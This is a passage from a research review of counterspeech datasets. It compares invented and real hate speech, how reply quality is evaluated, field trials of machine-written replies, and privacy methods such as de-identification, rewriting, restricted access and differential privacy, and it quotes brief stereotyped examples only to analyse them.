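No published study appears to compare how easily people can misuse a counterspeech model with and without stereotypical training data. The 2022 paper reports an automatic toxicity score, but only for the replies. The repetition rates for the dataset by Fanton and colleagues were measured on text that reviewers had already corrected, not on the unedited output a misuser would get from the model.

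Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning copies of one base model on different versions of the hateful half, starting with the same set of replies. One version would use stereotypical statements, another explicit but varied ones, and a third subtle ones. Existing collections such as ToxiGen and Latent Hatred could supply much of the text, so nobody would have to write new hate speech. The versions would need to match in length, number of messages and target groups. Researchers would also need to do some rewriting so that each reply fits its message.

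To find out where any hateful output came from, the researchers would test two more models. They would use the untouched base model to see what it could already write, and a copy fine-tuned only on replies to see whether the hateful half of the training data adds anything. They would then prompt every model for hateful messages, both about groups in the training data and about groups missing from it. Trained judges, not knowing which model wrote each message, would decide whether it was hateful and whether it made a new accusation or only reworded an old one. The researchers would also run the messages through several moderation filters.

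Suppose the base model wrote a usable hateful message in 30% of attempts, a version fine-tuned on stereotypical hate speech in 60%, and a version fine-tuned on varied hate speech in 70%. Using stereotypical data would then lower the rate by 10 percentage points compared with varied data, but the rate would still be 30 points above the base model's. The design would be worth keeping, but the claim that it nearly precludes misuse would be false. That claim could be true only if the base model rarely wrote usable messages and the version fine-tuned on stereotypical data did so no more often.

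To distinguish a rate of 40% from one of 50% by the usual statistical standards, the judges would need to read nearly 400 messages from each version, or about 2,000 across all five versions, including the two controls. This is fewer than the 2,700 pairs that annotators scored for Tekiroğlu and colleagues in 2020, so a group that can build a counterspeech dataset could also run the test. The researchers should train each version several times, because messages from a single trained model share its quirks. They would need to publish only the rates, not the models or the messages.

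## What is lost when the training examples are invented?

Dataset builders keep their invented examples of hate speech simple to limit misuse, but NGO staff have to answer whatever people post. If real hate speech looks different from the training examples, a model may answer it badly.

The case for expert-written corpora combines the claim that experts write better replies than ordinary users with the claim that invented hate speech prepares a model for real hate speech. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a corpus could contain excellent replies to messages that nobody would post.

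### How invented exchanges differ from real ones

One message in the dataset that Tekiroğlu and colleagues used in 2022 begins "Women are basically childlike, they remain this way most of their lives". It names the group and makes a claim about it, so a reply can contradict the claim directly. Suppose instead that a company announces its first female director and someone comments, "Better put tissues in the boardroom." The prejudice is much the same, but the comment mentions neither women nor emotions. A model given only the comment has no stated claim to contradict. A model also given the announcement still has to work out what the comment implies, and the commenter can dismiss any reply by saying it was a joke.

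In *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 496 messages from a later dataset in the CONAN family. In English, they classed 434 messages as explicit hate and only 41 as implicit. For the Spanish translations the counts were 303 and 167, so the boundary depends partly on the wording and on who is judging. Explicit messages were still the clear majority in Spanish, and also in Italian. The models tested wrote lower-rated replies to implicit stereotypes than to explicit ones, so a corpus like this has fewer examples of the kind of message that models handle less well.

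In *CATCH-ME*, Bonaldi and colleagues warn against treating the invented messages as "a comprehensive model" of natural hate speech and misinformation, which may be more implicit, ambiguous or dependent on context. They suggest that other researchers use the dataset as a controlled starting point and test how well the results carry over to real conversations.

Invented conversations also differ from real ones in structure. A *CATCH-ME* dialogue has two speakers who take turns for four to eight messages. In a forum thread, a dozen people may join in. Some agree with the hateful message, some change the subject, and its author may never come back. A model trained on two-speaker dialogues has no examples of choosing whom to answer.

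Context matters even in the tidy dialogues. For *CATCH-ME*, Bonaldi and colleagues tested programs that search fact-checking material for passages to support a reply. The best program found a relevant passage among its top ten results 46.4% of the time when it searched with only the latest hateful message, and 59.5% of the time when it also had the earlier messages. People leave more unsaid in real threads, so context probably matters at least as much there.

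Invented messages also tend to use standard spelling, whereas people who post abuse often alter words to get past filters. Experts could imitate these alterations. The Italian teenagers who acted out cyberbullying on WhatsApp wrote in their own slang, but slang dates quickly, and a corpus from 2019 will not contain the latest altered spellings.

### What organisations want to know before they reply

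In *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 74 studies of counterspeech in language technology and held focus groups with five organisations that work on online gender-based violence. They found a growing gap between the research and the needs of the people most affected by online abuse.

*CONAN* was built in close collaboration with NGOs, but many later researchers simply reused its data. Nearly half of the studies in the review took hate speech or counterspeech from an existing dataset, and two thirds of those used one from the CONAN family. In 26 studies, the researchers themselves or other academics labelled or judged the counterspeech. About 43% of the studies did not mention which group the hate speech targeted.

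Besides the words of a post, the organisations wanted to know when it had appeared, how many people had seen and shared it, how many followers its author had, and whether the author seemed to know the victim. These details affect whether to reply, since answering an old post can bring it new attention, and what tone to use. Participants from two organisations favoured sarcasm or shaming for someone with a large following, but a gentler reply, such as "What if this was your sister?", for a young person at risk of radicalisation. Two others described abuse in small communities, where the attacker often knows the victim and spreads lies or private images to isolate her. A general argument about women's equality would do little to stop this kind of abuse.

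A hate speech/counterspeech pair contains none of this information, and it leaves out the decision to reply. *The role of AI in counterspeech*, a report from the German research institute bidt, describes deciding whether and how to respond as a separate stage of the work that AI could support.

Inventing the examples only partly explains the missing context. Dinkar and colleagues found that crawled datasets lacked it too, even though the people who built them could have collected much of it from the platform. Experts could also invent this context, for instance by stating that a message comes from a 16-year-old with 40 followers. The review is good evidence of what these five organisations want, but Dinkar and colleagues did not test whether replies that use such details work better. Organisations that deal with other kinds of abuse may have different priorities.

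### Are experts' replies better?

In *Effectiveness of Counter-Speech against Abusive Content*, Damo, Cabrio and Villata (2025) rated 4,214 replies, 3,847 from *CONAN* and 367 from Twitter users. The table shows the average scores on their six criteria.

| Criterion | Scale | *CONAN* | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 1–3 | 2.72 | 1.96 |
| Fairness (a respectful tone) | 1–3 | 2.95 | 2.35 |
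| Evidence | 1–3 | 1.47 | 1.07 |
| Rebuttal of specific claims | 1–3 | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| Emotional appeal | 0–1 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Fit with the hateful message's tone and complexity | 0–1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Average of all six | 0.67–2.33 | 1.62 | 1.34 |

The experts scored higher on average, but almost four fifths of the difference came from clarity and politeness. They were only slightly better at rebutting specific claims, and most of their replies offered little or no evidence. This fits *CONAN*'s instructions to operators not to think too long.

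Three doctoral students with backgrounds in computer science developed the rating guidelines on a sample of 100 pairs, and one of them then rated the full dataset. They did not measure how hateful users or bystanders responded to the replies. The rating criteria resemble the NGO guidelines that the *CONAN* operators had followed, which asked for polite replies with credible evidence. The scores therefore show that the experts wrote as they had been trained to, but not that their replies change anyone's behaviour.

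Other researchers look at what happens after a reply. *Echoes of Discord* (2025) examines whether hateful Reddit users return to the conversation and whether they are still hateful when they do. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) studies whether new members of hateful communities stop posting after they encounter counterspeech. Researchers can measure these outcomes only in real conversations, so an invented corpus cannot show which of its replies would work.

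In the ratings by Damo and colleagues, the experts were also replying to short, explicit statements written for the purpose, while the Twitter users were replying to real tweets. A clear accusation is easier to answer clearly, so some of the experts' advantage may come from having an easier task.

The comparison of experts with crowd workers has the same problem. *On Zero-Shot Counterspeech Generation by LLMs* (2024) lists an average length of about 24 for the experts' replies to invented messages in *CONAN*, and about 16 for crowd workers' replies to real posts from Reddit and Gab, another social network. The experts may have had more to say, or the invented messages may have contained more to answer. Researchers could separate the two effects by having experts and ordinary users reply to the same mixture of invented and real messages.

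### Leaving a target group out of training

In 2022 Tekiroğlu and colleagues tested how a model responds to hateful messages about a group that is missing from its training data. They took 600 pairs of messages and replies about each of five groups: Jews, LGBT+ people, migrants, Muslims and women. They fine-tuned five copies of GPT-2, each without the pairs about one of these groups. All five copies were also trained on pairs about people of colour and disabled people. Each copy generated five replies to every message about the group left out of its training data, and a program kept the reply closest in wording to the one in the dataset.

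One of their measures, ROUGE-L, scores the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1, based on the longest series of words they share in the same order. The five copies scored between 0.160 and 0.176, compared with 0.264 for GPT-2 when its training data covered all the groups. The researchers conclude that a new target group is harder for the model than a new message about a familiar group.

The size of the drop is uncertain, because the higher score came from the best of 20 replies and the lower ones from the best of five. The copies also had about 3,100 training pairs, compared with about 4,000 for the original model. ROUGE-L also penalises good replies that use different words, and the replies to unfamiliar groups contained more new wording. The researchers relied on automatic measures here, so it is unclear how many of these replies an NGO would have rejected.

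The copies trained without examples of hatred of women or of Muslims scored highest. The researchers attribute this to related groups that remained in the training data, LGBT+ people for women and Jews for Muslims. Across the five copies, scores were lower when the dataset's replies about the missing group differed more from its replies about the most similar remaining group, with a correlation of about −0.89. When the researchers left the most similar group out of the calculation, the correlation weakened to about −0.42.

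They conclude that good results require a related group in the training data. This is plausible, but it rests on only five models. They also left the related group in the training data and removed it only from the calculation, so they did not directly test what happens without it. If they are right, a corpus about Muslims and Jews might help a model answer hatred of Sikhs but do little to help it answer hatred of disabled people.

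This experiment changed only the target group. The unfamiliar messages came from the same dataset and had the same plain style, whereas a real post can differ from the training examples in target, style and setting at once.

### From invented hate to real threads

Few studies have directly tested how well invented exchanges carry over to real ones. When Chung and colleagues had a simple program search *CONAN* for answers to real hateful tweets, judges agreed that at most 27% of the replies were very relevant. But the program could only pick an existing reply, and a model that writes its own might do much better.

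Damo and colleagues tested a different task, training classifiers to predict their six quality ratings. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The best classifier averaged 0.96 when its training data included both *CONAN* and Twitter replies. When the researchers trained on *CONAN* alone and tested on Twitter, the best average was 0.66. That classifier scored only 0.38 for fairness, probably because *CONAN* contains almost no rude replies to learn from. But training on Twitter and testing on *CONAN* also gave a best average of 0.66. The two datasets clearly differ, but these results do not show that invented text is worse training data.

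The closest test of a text generator is *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, by Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026). They collected 128 toxic comments from 35 threads in five Reddit communities about American politics, and had versions of Llama 2 13B reply to them. The versions differed in the context they received and in their fine-tuning data.

The researchers gave some versions only the toxic comment. Others also received earlier messages in the thread, ten previous comments by the same user, or a summary of the user's style and interests. For fine-tuning, they used three sources: the mostly machine-drafted pairs from Fanton and colleagues' dataset, replies that crowd workers had written to real Reddit comments, and about 7,500 ordinary exchanges from the five communities.

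Almost 4,800 crowd workers rated replies from seven versions on five-point scales. The researchers measured persuasiveness by asking how likely each reply was to make the toxic user return in a more civil way, and how likely it was to make the wider conversation more civil. About half the raters saw only the comment and the reply. The others also saw the community's name, the previous message and a summary of the user.

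Context helped when the researchers put it in the prompt of the model they had not fine-tuned. Raters who saw no context themselves judged this model's replies more suitable and more likely to persuade the toxic user when it had the thread and the user's history than when it had no context. Among raters who did see the context, the version with only the thread scored higher on persuading the user. Most other gains were too small to distinguish from chance, and individual raters often disagreed about which replies were best.

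All four fine-tuned versions did worse than the original model on relevance, suitability, truthfulness and persuasiveness, although they sounded more human. The table shows the results of an automatic check of their replies. "No moderating language" means a reply neither told the user what to do nor appealed to a norm of behaviour.

| Fine-tuning data | Context in the prompt | No moderating language | Toxic | Average length (tokens) |
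|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% | 0% | 56 |
| None | Thread | 0% | 0% | 59 |
| None | Thread and user's history | 0% | 0% | 74 |
| Crowd workers' replies | User's history | 35.9% | 5.5% | 12 |
| Machine-drafted pairs and crowd workers' replies | User's history | 65.6% | 3.1% | 14 |
| Machine-drafted pairs and Reddit exchanges | None | 80.5% | 13.3% | 19 |
| Machine-drafted pairs and Reddit exchanges | Thread and user's history | 90.6% | 8.6% | 17 |

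Of the replies from a version fine-tuned only on the machine-drafted pairs, 0.8% were toxic, but 82.8% contained no moderating language. Cima and colleagues explain that a model trained on these pairs learns to argue against a claim without addressing the person who made it. This is a failure if the aim is to tell someone to behave, but many NGOs would consider a factual rebuttal good counterspeech. The toxicity came mainly from the Reddit exchanges, 19% of which counted as toxic, compared with 5% of the machine-drafted pairs.

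This study does not prove that invented examples prepare a model badly for real threads. The crowd workers did not rate the version trained only on the machine-drafted pairs, so its replies may have been better or worse than those of the other fine-tuned versions. The version trained only on replies to real Reddit comments also did worse than the original model, so fine-tuning on short replies seems to have hurt this model whether the hateful messages were real or invented.

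A proper test would fine-tune one copy of a model on invented hateful messages and another on real ones, with equally good replies in both sets, and then compare the copies on the same new posts. None of these studies does this. *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (2024) comes close, because its models answer posts by real Reddit users, but its fine-tuning data combines Reddit pairs with *CONAN* and two other datasets, so its results cannot isolate the effect of the invented pairs.

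### What happened when machine-written replies reached hateful users

*Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023) called for tests of machine-written counterspeech on real platforms. In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (2024), Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel report a test they ran on X (formerly Twitter) in June and July 2024. They randomly assigned users who had just posted hate speech to receive one of four kinds of reply or none. Their analysis covers 2,664 users.

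Half of the replies were fixed messages the researchers had written in advance. Llama 3 70B, a larger and newer model than the one in the Reddit study, wrote the others, tailoring each to the hateful post it answered. Each reply either appealed to empathy or warned about the consequences of such posts. The researchers then followed the users for two weeks.

| Reply | Users who deleted the post | Later hateful posts per user | Change in toxicity |
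|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Fixed, empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Fixed, warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| Tailored, empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| Tailored, warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

After adjusting for differences between users, the researchers found that a fixed warning reduced later hateful posts by about one per user (p = 0.022). People who received a tailored appeal to empathy were 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete their post than those who received no reply (p = 0.035). Compared with fixed versions, tailored warnings led to 0.84 more hateful posts, and tailored appeals to empathy led to a larger rise in toxicity.

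The evidence of harm is fairly weak. The main analysis made 18 comparisons, of which about one would fall below the usual threshold of p = 0.05 by chance. Four did, but none had a p-value below 0.02, so none would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The trial gives stronger reason to doubt that tailored replies bring a large benefit, at least on X. Earlier field experiments had found that fixed messages reduced hate speech, and Bär and colleagues suggest that the platform has since become more hostile.

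The trial also does not show that people write better counterspeech than machines. People wrote all the fixed messages and a model wrote all the tailored ones, so either the author or the tailoring could explain the difference. To separate these explanations, a trial would need to send some users replies that an expert had tailored to their posts.

The trial also doesn't test invented training examples, because the researchers prompted Llama 3 without fine-tuning it on any counterspeech dataset. But it shows the danger of relying on ratings. The crowd workers in the Reddit study thought context made replies more persuasive, but when Bär and colleagues tailored replies to users' posts, the users did not behave better.

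### Is context worth the personal data it needs?

Developers can include the relevant thread in a model's prompt when it writes a reply, so they may not need to train it on real conversations to give it that context. Cima and colleagues consider this safer than fine-tuning because it preserved the quality of the replies. It also protects privacy better, because a model does not memorise a thread that appears only in its prompt. The operator still handles real people's posts and should not keep them longer than necessary.

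A user's comment history is more intrusive. In communities about politics, ten comments can easily reveal someone's political opinions, which European law treats as sensitive. Cima and colleagues used the comments only as a guide to style and topics and did not set out to infer sensitive traits, but a model given the raw comments still receives those opinions. They acknowledge that the same technique could also help someone write manipulative political messages for particular people.

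The evidence for accepting this intrusion is weak. The model achieved one of the two significant gains in persuasiveness with the thread alone, and the researchers compared the versions with the model without context, not with each other. Histories are also often unavailable. The researchers began with 292 toxic comments but kept only the 128 whose authors had posted at least 20 times, so a system that depended on such a history would have failed for more than half of the original comments.

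Some of the context that the organisations asked for, such as the date of a post and the number of people who have seen it, reveals little about the post's author and can help an NGO decide whether to reply. Finding out whether the attacker knows the victim requires a closer look at both people, so a trained person should probably make that judgement case by case.

Some useful information comes from the message itself. In *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, Damo and colleagues gave models a description of the prejudice in each message, including what kind of trait it attributed to the group and how far it generalised. Three native speakers rated the resulting replies to 25 English messages. The average score rose from 3.89 out of 5 with the message alone to 4.53 with the description. A one-sentence statement of the underlying stereotype did not help on its own, but combining it with the description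 raised the score to 4.63.

People had prepared or checked these descriptions, so a working system would need staff or another model to do the same for each new post. The ratings also do not show whether hateful users would respond better. But the method needs no information about the author's past, and builders could add such descriptions to an invented corpus, along with more implicit messages like the comment about tissues.

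## Can real users' text be protected well enough to train on?

Builders still use real posts, which have a realism that invented ones lack. Eleven of the 20 counterspeech datasets in Bonaldi and colleagues' survey contain crawled text. A builder who wants real text can edit it, control who reads it, ask its authors for permission, or limit what a model can learn from any one author.

### Removing names and identifiers

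The usual first step is to run a program that replaces names, phone numbers, addresses and similar details with labels such as "[NAME]" and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, recognises details such as phone numbers by their format and uses a trained model to find names and places. A general-purpose language model can do the same job from written instructions.

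Three tests show how much these tools miss. *CAPID* (Ponomarenko, Abedini and colleagues, 2026) used 150 real excerpts from Reddit and counted occupations, illnesses and family details as personal. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) used templates to produce messages with typing errors, missing punctuation and mixed languages. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) used records that a language model wrote in 25 languages, and reported separately on the most sensitive details, such as health, religion and criminal offences. The table shows the share of details each tool found.

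| Text | Presidio | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Real Reddit excerpts (Ponomarenko and colleagues) | 50% | 91% (GPT-4.1-mini) |
| Messy invented messages (Zafar and Nowaczyk) | 78% | 79% (Qwen2.5 3B) |
| Most sensitive details in invented records (Vats and colleagues) | 7% | 77% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |

On tidy versions of the messages, Presidio found 89% of the details and Qwen 92%, so informal writing alone lowers both tools' scores by more than ten percentage points. Presidio scores low in the other two rows partly because it is designed to detect only a fixed list of identifiers, which doesn't include illnesses.

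Tests on invented data probably overstate how well tools remove identifiers. *CyberCane* (2026), a study of phishing detection, says this of its own tests, in which researchers planted made-up identifiers in emails. When people checked 28 emails for identifiers that were already there, 8 of the 25 personal ones remained after redaction. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 56%.

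Even a tool that finds 91% of details leaves many people exposed. If someone's posts contain ten details and the tool has an independent 91% chance of finding each, it finds all ten only 39% of the time (0.91¹⁰). *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) measured how often tools missed at least one name in narratives of criminal cases. Presidio did so in 71.3% of cases, OpenAI's Privacy Filter in 66.6%, and a tool that used GPT-5.4 in 22.8%.

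The most accurate models also tend to run on another company's servers, so a builder who uses them has to send that company the unprotected posts. Ponomarenko and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model that a builder can run locally, and it found 81% of the details in the Reddit excerpts.

Removing more details makes the text less useful. In an example from the same researchers, a warehouse supervisor with back pain asks how to be less tired after work, and a tool that hides the job and the back pain makes the question almost impossible to answer. Hate speech is harder to handle because a tool that hides every mention of religion or ethnicity also deletes the group under attack, so the reply to the hateful message makes no sense. The builder must keep "Muslims" in the message but remove "as a Muslim nurse in Leeds" from the reply, and a program that removes details by category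 cannot distinguish between them.

Someone can still find the author of a perfectly cleaned post by searching for its remaining words. The newest models can sometimes identify the author without a search. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 single comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. With no web access and no list of candidates, the model named the right account for 69% of the comments. This ability depends on having seen a lot of the person's writing in training. Another model, Opus 5.5, recognised none of the accounts that had not posted in the same forum before. Removing names therefore protects an occasional user much better than a volunteer who answers hate speech every day.

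### Rewriting the text

In *DisCGen*, Hassan and Alikhani (2023) edited real replies more heavily. They collected comments from 14 Reddit forums and labelled about 3,900 comment-reply pairs, but only 250 contained both hate speech and constructive counterspeech. Annotators then removed profanity and first-person references from the replies, changing as little as possible and keeping the original meaning and style.

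The edits were meant to make the replies suitable for a text generator, not to protect the people who wrote them. They do help privacy a little, since a reply that no longer begins "As a gay man" reveals less about its author. But the researchers left the hateful comments unchanged, and light editing preserves long runs of original words that someone could search for to find the original reply. Their instruction to keep the user's style made the replies more realistic but also less anonymous.

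A language model can rewrite text more thoroughly, but it does so reliably only when told which passages to change. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) tested a small model on rewriting judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and measured how many word sequences still pointed to the original document. About 60% did when the model had a general instruction to rewrite, compared with 0.2% when it had a list of the distinctive passages to change.

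This targeted rewriting hardly changed the meaning of the judgments, which scored 0.959 out of 1 for similarity, compared with 0.974 for general rewriting. For Wikipedia biographies, the score fell from 0.989 to 0.733. A biography consists largely of facts that are true of one person, so less is left once those are removed. Someone's post about their own experience of abuse is probably closer to a biography than to a judgment.

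*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) found that simple paraphrasing often keeps the sentence structure and phrasing that identify an author, and that rewriting aimed at those features hides the author better. Desai and colleagues likewise conclude that AI rewriting only partly protects authors from being identified.

Rewriting can therefore defeat a search if the builder lists the distinctive passages and checks that they are gone. But each change takes the text further from what the user wrote. A completely rewritten reply is close to an expert-written one that borrows a real user's argument.

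A builder can also replace only one half of each pair. *Low-Resource Counterspeech Generation for Indic Languages* (Das, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) presents 5,062 pairs of real abusive tweets in Bengali and Hindi and replies written by 11 trained annotators. No real counterspeaker appears in the dataset, so nobody can use it to track one down, but the people who posted the abuse and anyone they named can still be searched for. The benefit is more varied abuse, which scored 0.80 on a diversity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.52 for the hateful messages in Fanton and colleagues' dataset. Some of that gap may come from the difference in languages rather than from who wrote the messages.

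### Restricting access

A builder can leave the text unchanged and limit who receives it. Hassan and Alikhani share their data on request, and researchers often do the same with more sensitive collections, such as posts about suicide. Recipients may have to sign an agreement not to identify anyone, pass on the files or use them for another purpose. A stricter option is to keep the text on the builder's server, where approved researchers can run programs on it but cannot download it.

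Sharing the dataset only with approved users who sign an agreement keeps all of the text's realism and stops hostile strangers from searching it for accounts to attack. It also makes deletion more practical, because the builder knows who has a copy and can ask them all to remove a post. But approved users can still read every word, and the agreement binds only the people who signed it. If one of them releases a generator trained on the text, it can repeat passages to people who never signed. The agreement therefore needs to cover trained models as well as files.

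Restricted access also does nothing for users who object to being in the collection at all. Only the researchers have agreed to anything.

### Asking people to donate their text

Under European law, people can get a copy of the data a platform holds about them, and they can donate it to researchers. This addresses consent directly, because donors can learn what the model is for before they decide and can leave out anything they want to keep private.

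Consent is difficult to get because a conversation belongs to more than one person. Scatter Lab ran into this problem when app users handed over chats that other people had helped to write. If 20% of all users agreed to donate their text and the two writers of a pair of messages decided independently, both would agree for only 4% of pairs. The share would be lower for hate speech, because people who post abuse are less likely to agree than most.

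A builder could ask experienced counterspeakers to donate only their own replies, then invent a hateful message to pair with each one. The counterspeech would be real and shared by choice, but someone could still find a donor's account by searching for the text of an unedited reply. Donors would need to understand that risk and be able to withdraw before training begins, because removing one person's influence from a finished model usually means retraining it.

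None of the 20 datasets in the survey by Bonaldi and colleagues came from donations, so the case for using donated text is theoretical. Volunteers would probably also differ from other users, and might donate the replies they are proudest of.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy takes a different approach. The builder trains on the real text but uses a randomised procedure that limits how much any one record can affect the result. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the standard definition. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. A training procedure A is differentially private if, for every set of possible outcomes S,

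P(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in S) + δ

Adding or removing one record can therefore raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. At ε = 1 the factor e^ε is about 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is about 2,981.

A model that never saw the post with Tomas's phone number and guessed digits at random had a 0.001% chance of producing the number at least once in 1,000 attempts. If the post is one record in the training dataset, that chance can rise to at most 0.0027% plus δ at ε = 1, or 3% plus δ at ε = 8. With ordinary training, in the earlier example, it was 63%. The guarantee covers the trained model and everything anyone does with it, so the limit applies to all 1,000 attempts together.

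ε = 8 guarantees very little about something that was already fairly likely. If an attacker had a 1% chance of guessing someone's religion without their post, the upper limit with it is 2,981 times higher, which is far above 100%. The real risk is often much lower than the upper limit, but only the limit is proven.

### Clipping and noise

In ordinary training, a digit of Tomas's number pushed eighteen times as hard as a predictable word. Private training removes this advantage.

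At each step, the procedure computes a separate gradient for each record in a batch. A gradient is a list of numbers that describes how the record would change the model's parameters. If its overall length exceeds a fixed limit C, the procedure shrinks it to length C, which is called clipping. With C = 1, a gradient of length 18 shrinks to 1, while one of length 0.5 stays the same. The procedure then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise whose size is proportional to C, and updates the model with the average.

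Because one record can contribute no more than C, the noise can hide whether that record was in the training data. A language habit that appears in thousands of records stands out from the noise because its contributions add up. This is why private training needs a lot of data. Google's VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, used about 518,000 stretches of text at each training step (*VaultGemma*, 2025).

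### One message or one person

Differential privacy protects individual records, and the builder decides what counts as a record. If each message is a record, people who wrote many messages get a weaker guarantee. Under the general rule that Chua and colleagues give, a person with k records has protection of only kε. At ε = 1, writing eight messages instead of one raises the factor e^ε that applies to that person from about 2.7 to about 2,981. For someone with 200 messages, the factor has 87 digits, which is no meaningful protection. Tighter calculations exist for this kind of training, but people who write more still get less protection.

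The number of messages per user can vary widely. In the Enron emails, the median sender in Chua and colleagues' training data wrote two messages and the most prolific wrote 5,049. A builder can cap the number of messages taken from each person, or average the gradients of each person's messages and clip the average, so that someone with 500 messages has no more influence on the model than someone with one.

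Protecting whole users in this way lowers quality. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-2 on up to ten emails per sender and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each point. Perplexity rose from 19.5 without privacy protection to 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1. User-level protection also does not cover what other people quote from someone or write about them. A hate speech/counterspeech pair has two authors, so the builder would have to count it towards both.

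### What recent private models can do

VaultGemma is the best test of a model trained privately from the start. Its guarantee has ε of at most 2 and covers any stretch of 1,024 tokens. The developers gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, exact or approximate, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorised some passages. (As Noor and colleagues showed, this does not protect text that someone adds later by ordinary fine-tuning.)

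Other researchers have applied differential privacy during fine-tuning, which is closer to what a counterspeech builder would do. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles and checked the claims it then made about recent AI products.

To make private synthetic text, a builder fine-tunes a model privately, has it write a new dataset and publishes that instead of the posts. Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, did this with Reddit posts about mental illness and suicide. Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026), in *ContinuousBench*, invented a world of fictional creatures, so that a model could learn the facts only from the training text. They generated synthetic text from records about this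 world, trained a second copy of the same model on that text and asked the copy about facts that had each appeared in about 200 of the original records.

| Study | Protected unit | ε | Measure | Without privacy | With privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VaultGemma* | 1,024 tokens | 2 | Trivia questions answered correctly | 39.8% (Gemma 3 1B) | 11.2% |
| Ramesh and colleagues | 512 tokens | 8 | Correct claims | 37.7% | 31.6% |
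| Çano and Habernal | One post | 1 | Average length in tokens | 144–153 | 62–84 |
| Liu and colleagues | One record | 10 | Questions about creatures answered correctly | 92.5% | 3.9% |

The first row probably overstates how much privacy hurts performance, because Gemma 3 1B also learned from different data. VaultGemma's developers compare it to ordinary models from about five years earlier. In the second row, the private model at ε = 8 learned nothing measurable about the new subject. Its loss looks small only because the model already scored 32.9% before fine-tuning.

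Liu and colleagues' result is the most discouraging. They also tried ε = 100, where the formal limit is a 44-digit factor that guarantees practically nothing, and accuracy still reached only 13.7%. About 200 records supported each fact, so the facts were not one person's secrets. The researchers suggest that clipping is the cause, because names and numbers are hard for the model to predict and so produce large gradients, which clipping shrinks the most. If so, the mechanism that protects Tomas's phone number would also suppress a statistic that hundreds of people had quoted.

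Style survived much better. Synthetic text generated without privacy protection scored 0.83 for similarity to the original, and text generated at ε = 10 scored 0.73, on a scale where 1 means that two collections are indistinguishable. But in *SynBench*, private synthetic text differed more from real text than two samples of real text did from each other, for every method and ε tested. Çano and Habernal's synthetic posts also became less grammatical and more repetitive as privacy increased.

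The loss of facts shown in these figures may matter less for counterspeech, because a generator can take its facts from a fact-checking article in the prompt, as in *CATCH-ME*, and learn only the manner of replying from its training data. Small datasets are a more serious obstacle. Ramesh and colleagues mixed 20,000 extra articles into their training data because private training needs large collections, and Liu and colleagues used about 200,000 examples, but Hassan and Alikhani found only 250 usable pairs. With so few pairs, the noise would probably obscure most of what a model could learn. None of these studies tested a counterspeech dataset, so this is an inference from how the method works.

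### Abuse and consent need separate work

Differential privacy is designed to keep patterns that many records share, and hostility is one such pattern. If half the replies in a dataset are insulting, a privately trained model can learn to insult people without revealing who wrote the insults. Removing names or restricting access doesn't remove the insults either. VaultGemma's developers filtered unsafe text out of their training data as a separate step.

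Automatic filters are unreliable on this subject. When Hassan and Alikhani used GPT-3 to write counterspeech from their edited examples, human judges found none of it offensive towards any group, but a classifier marked 20% as offensive. Most of these were false alarms about replies that mentioned minorities or other sensitive topics. A builder who relied on such a filter would discard good replies along with bad ones, so people need to check at least the borderline cases. They can check private synthetic text and filter it without weakening the privacy guarantee, as long as nobody consults the original posts.

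Formal privacy guarantees do not replace consent either. They limit what others can learn from the finished model, but someone must still collect, store and process the original messages. If Scatter Lab had trained its model with such guarantees, it would still have used people's private messages without proper consent. Users may also object to what their messages are used for, however well the developer hides their contributions.

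### The methods side by side

Bonaldi and colleagues compare ways of collecting counterspeech by quantity, diversity, permanence and how well the replies follow NGO guidelines. Only machine drafting with human editing does well on all four. They do not rate privacy, and they record whether the text is real but not how realistic it is. Almost every method here does better on one of privacy and realism and worse on the other.

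Builders can combine methods, for instance by rewriting posts and then sharing them only under an agreement. They can also train a model on invented pairs and use real posts only to test it. A few hundred posts on a restricted server would show how the model handles real abuse, and it could not memorise them because it would not be trained on them. In the table, "abuse" refers to hostility in the replies.

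| Method | Privacy | Abuse | Realism | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing identifiers | Weak: tools miss details, and searches find the remaining words | Remains | High | Low, plus checking |
| Rewriting | Fairly good if the builder tests for traces | Editors can remove it | Falls as editing increases | Finding and editing suitable pairs |
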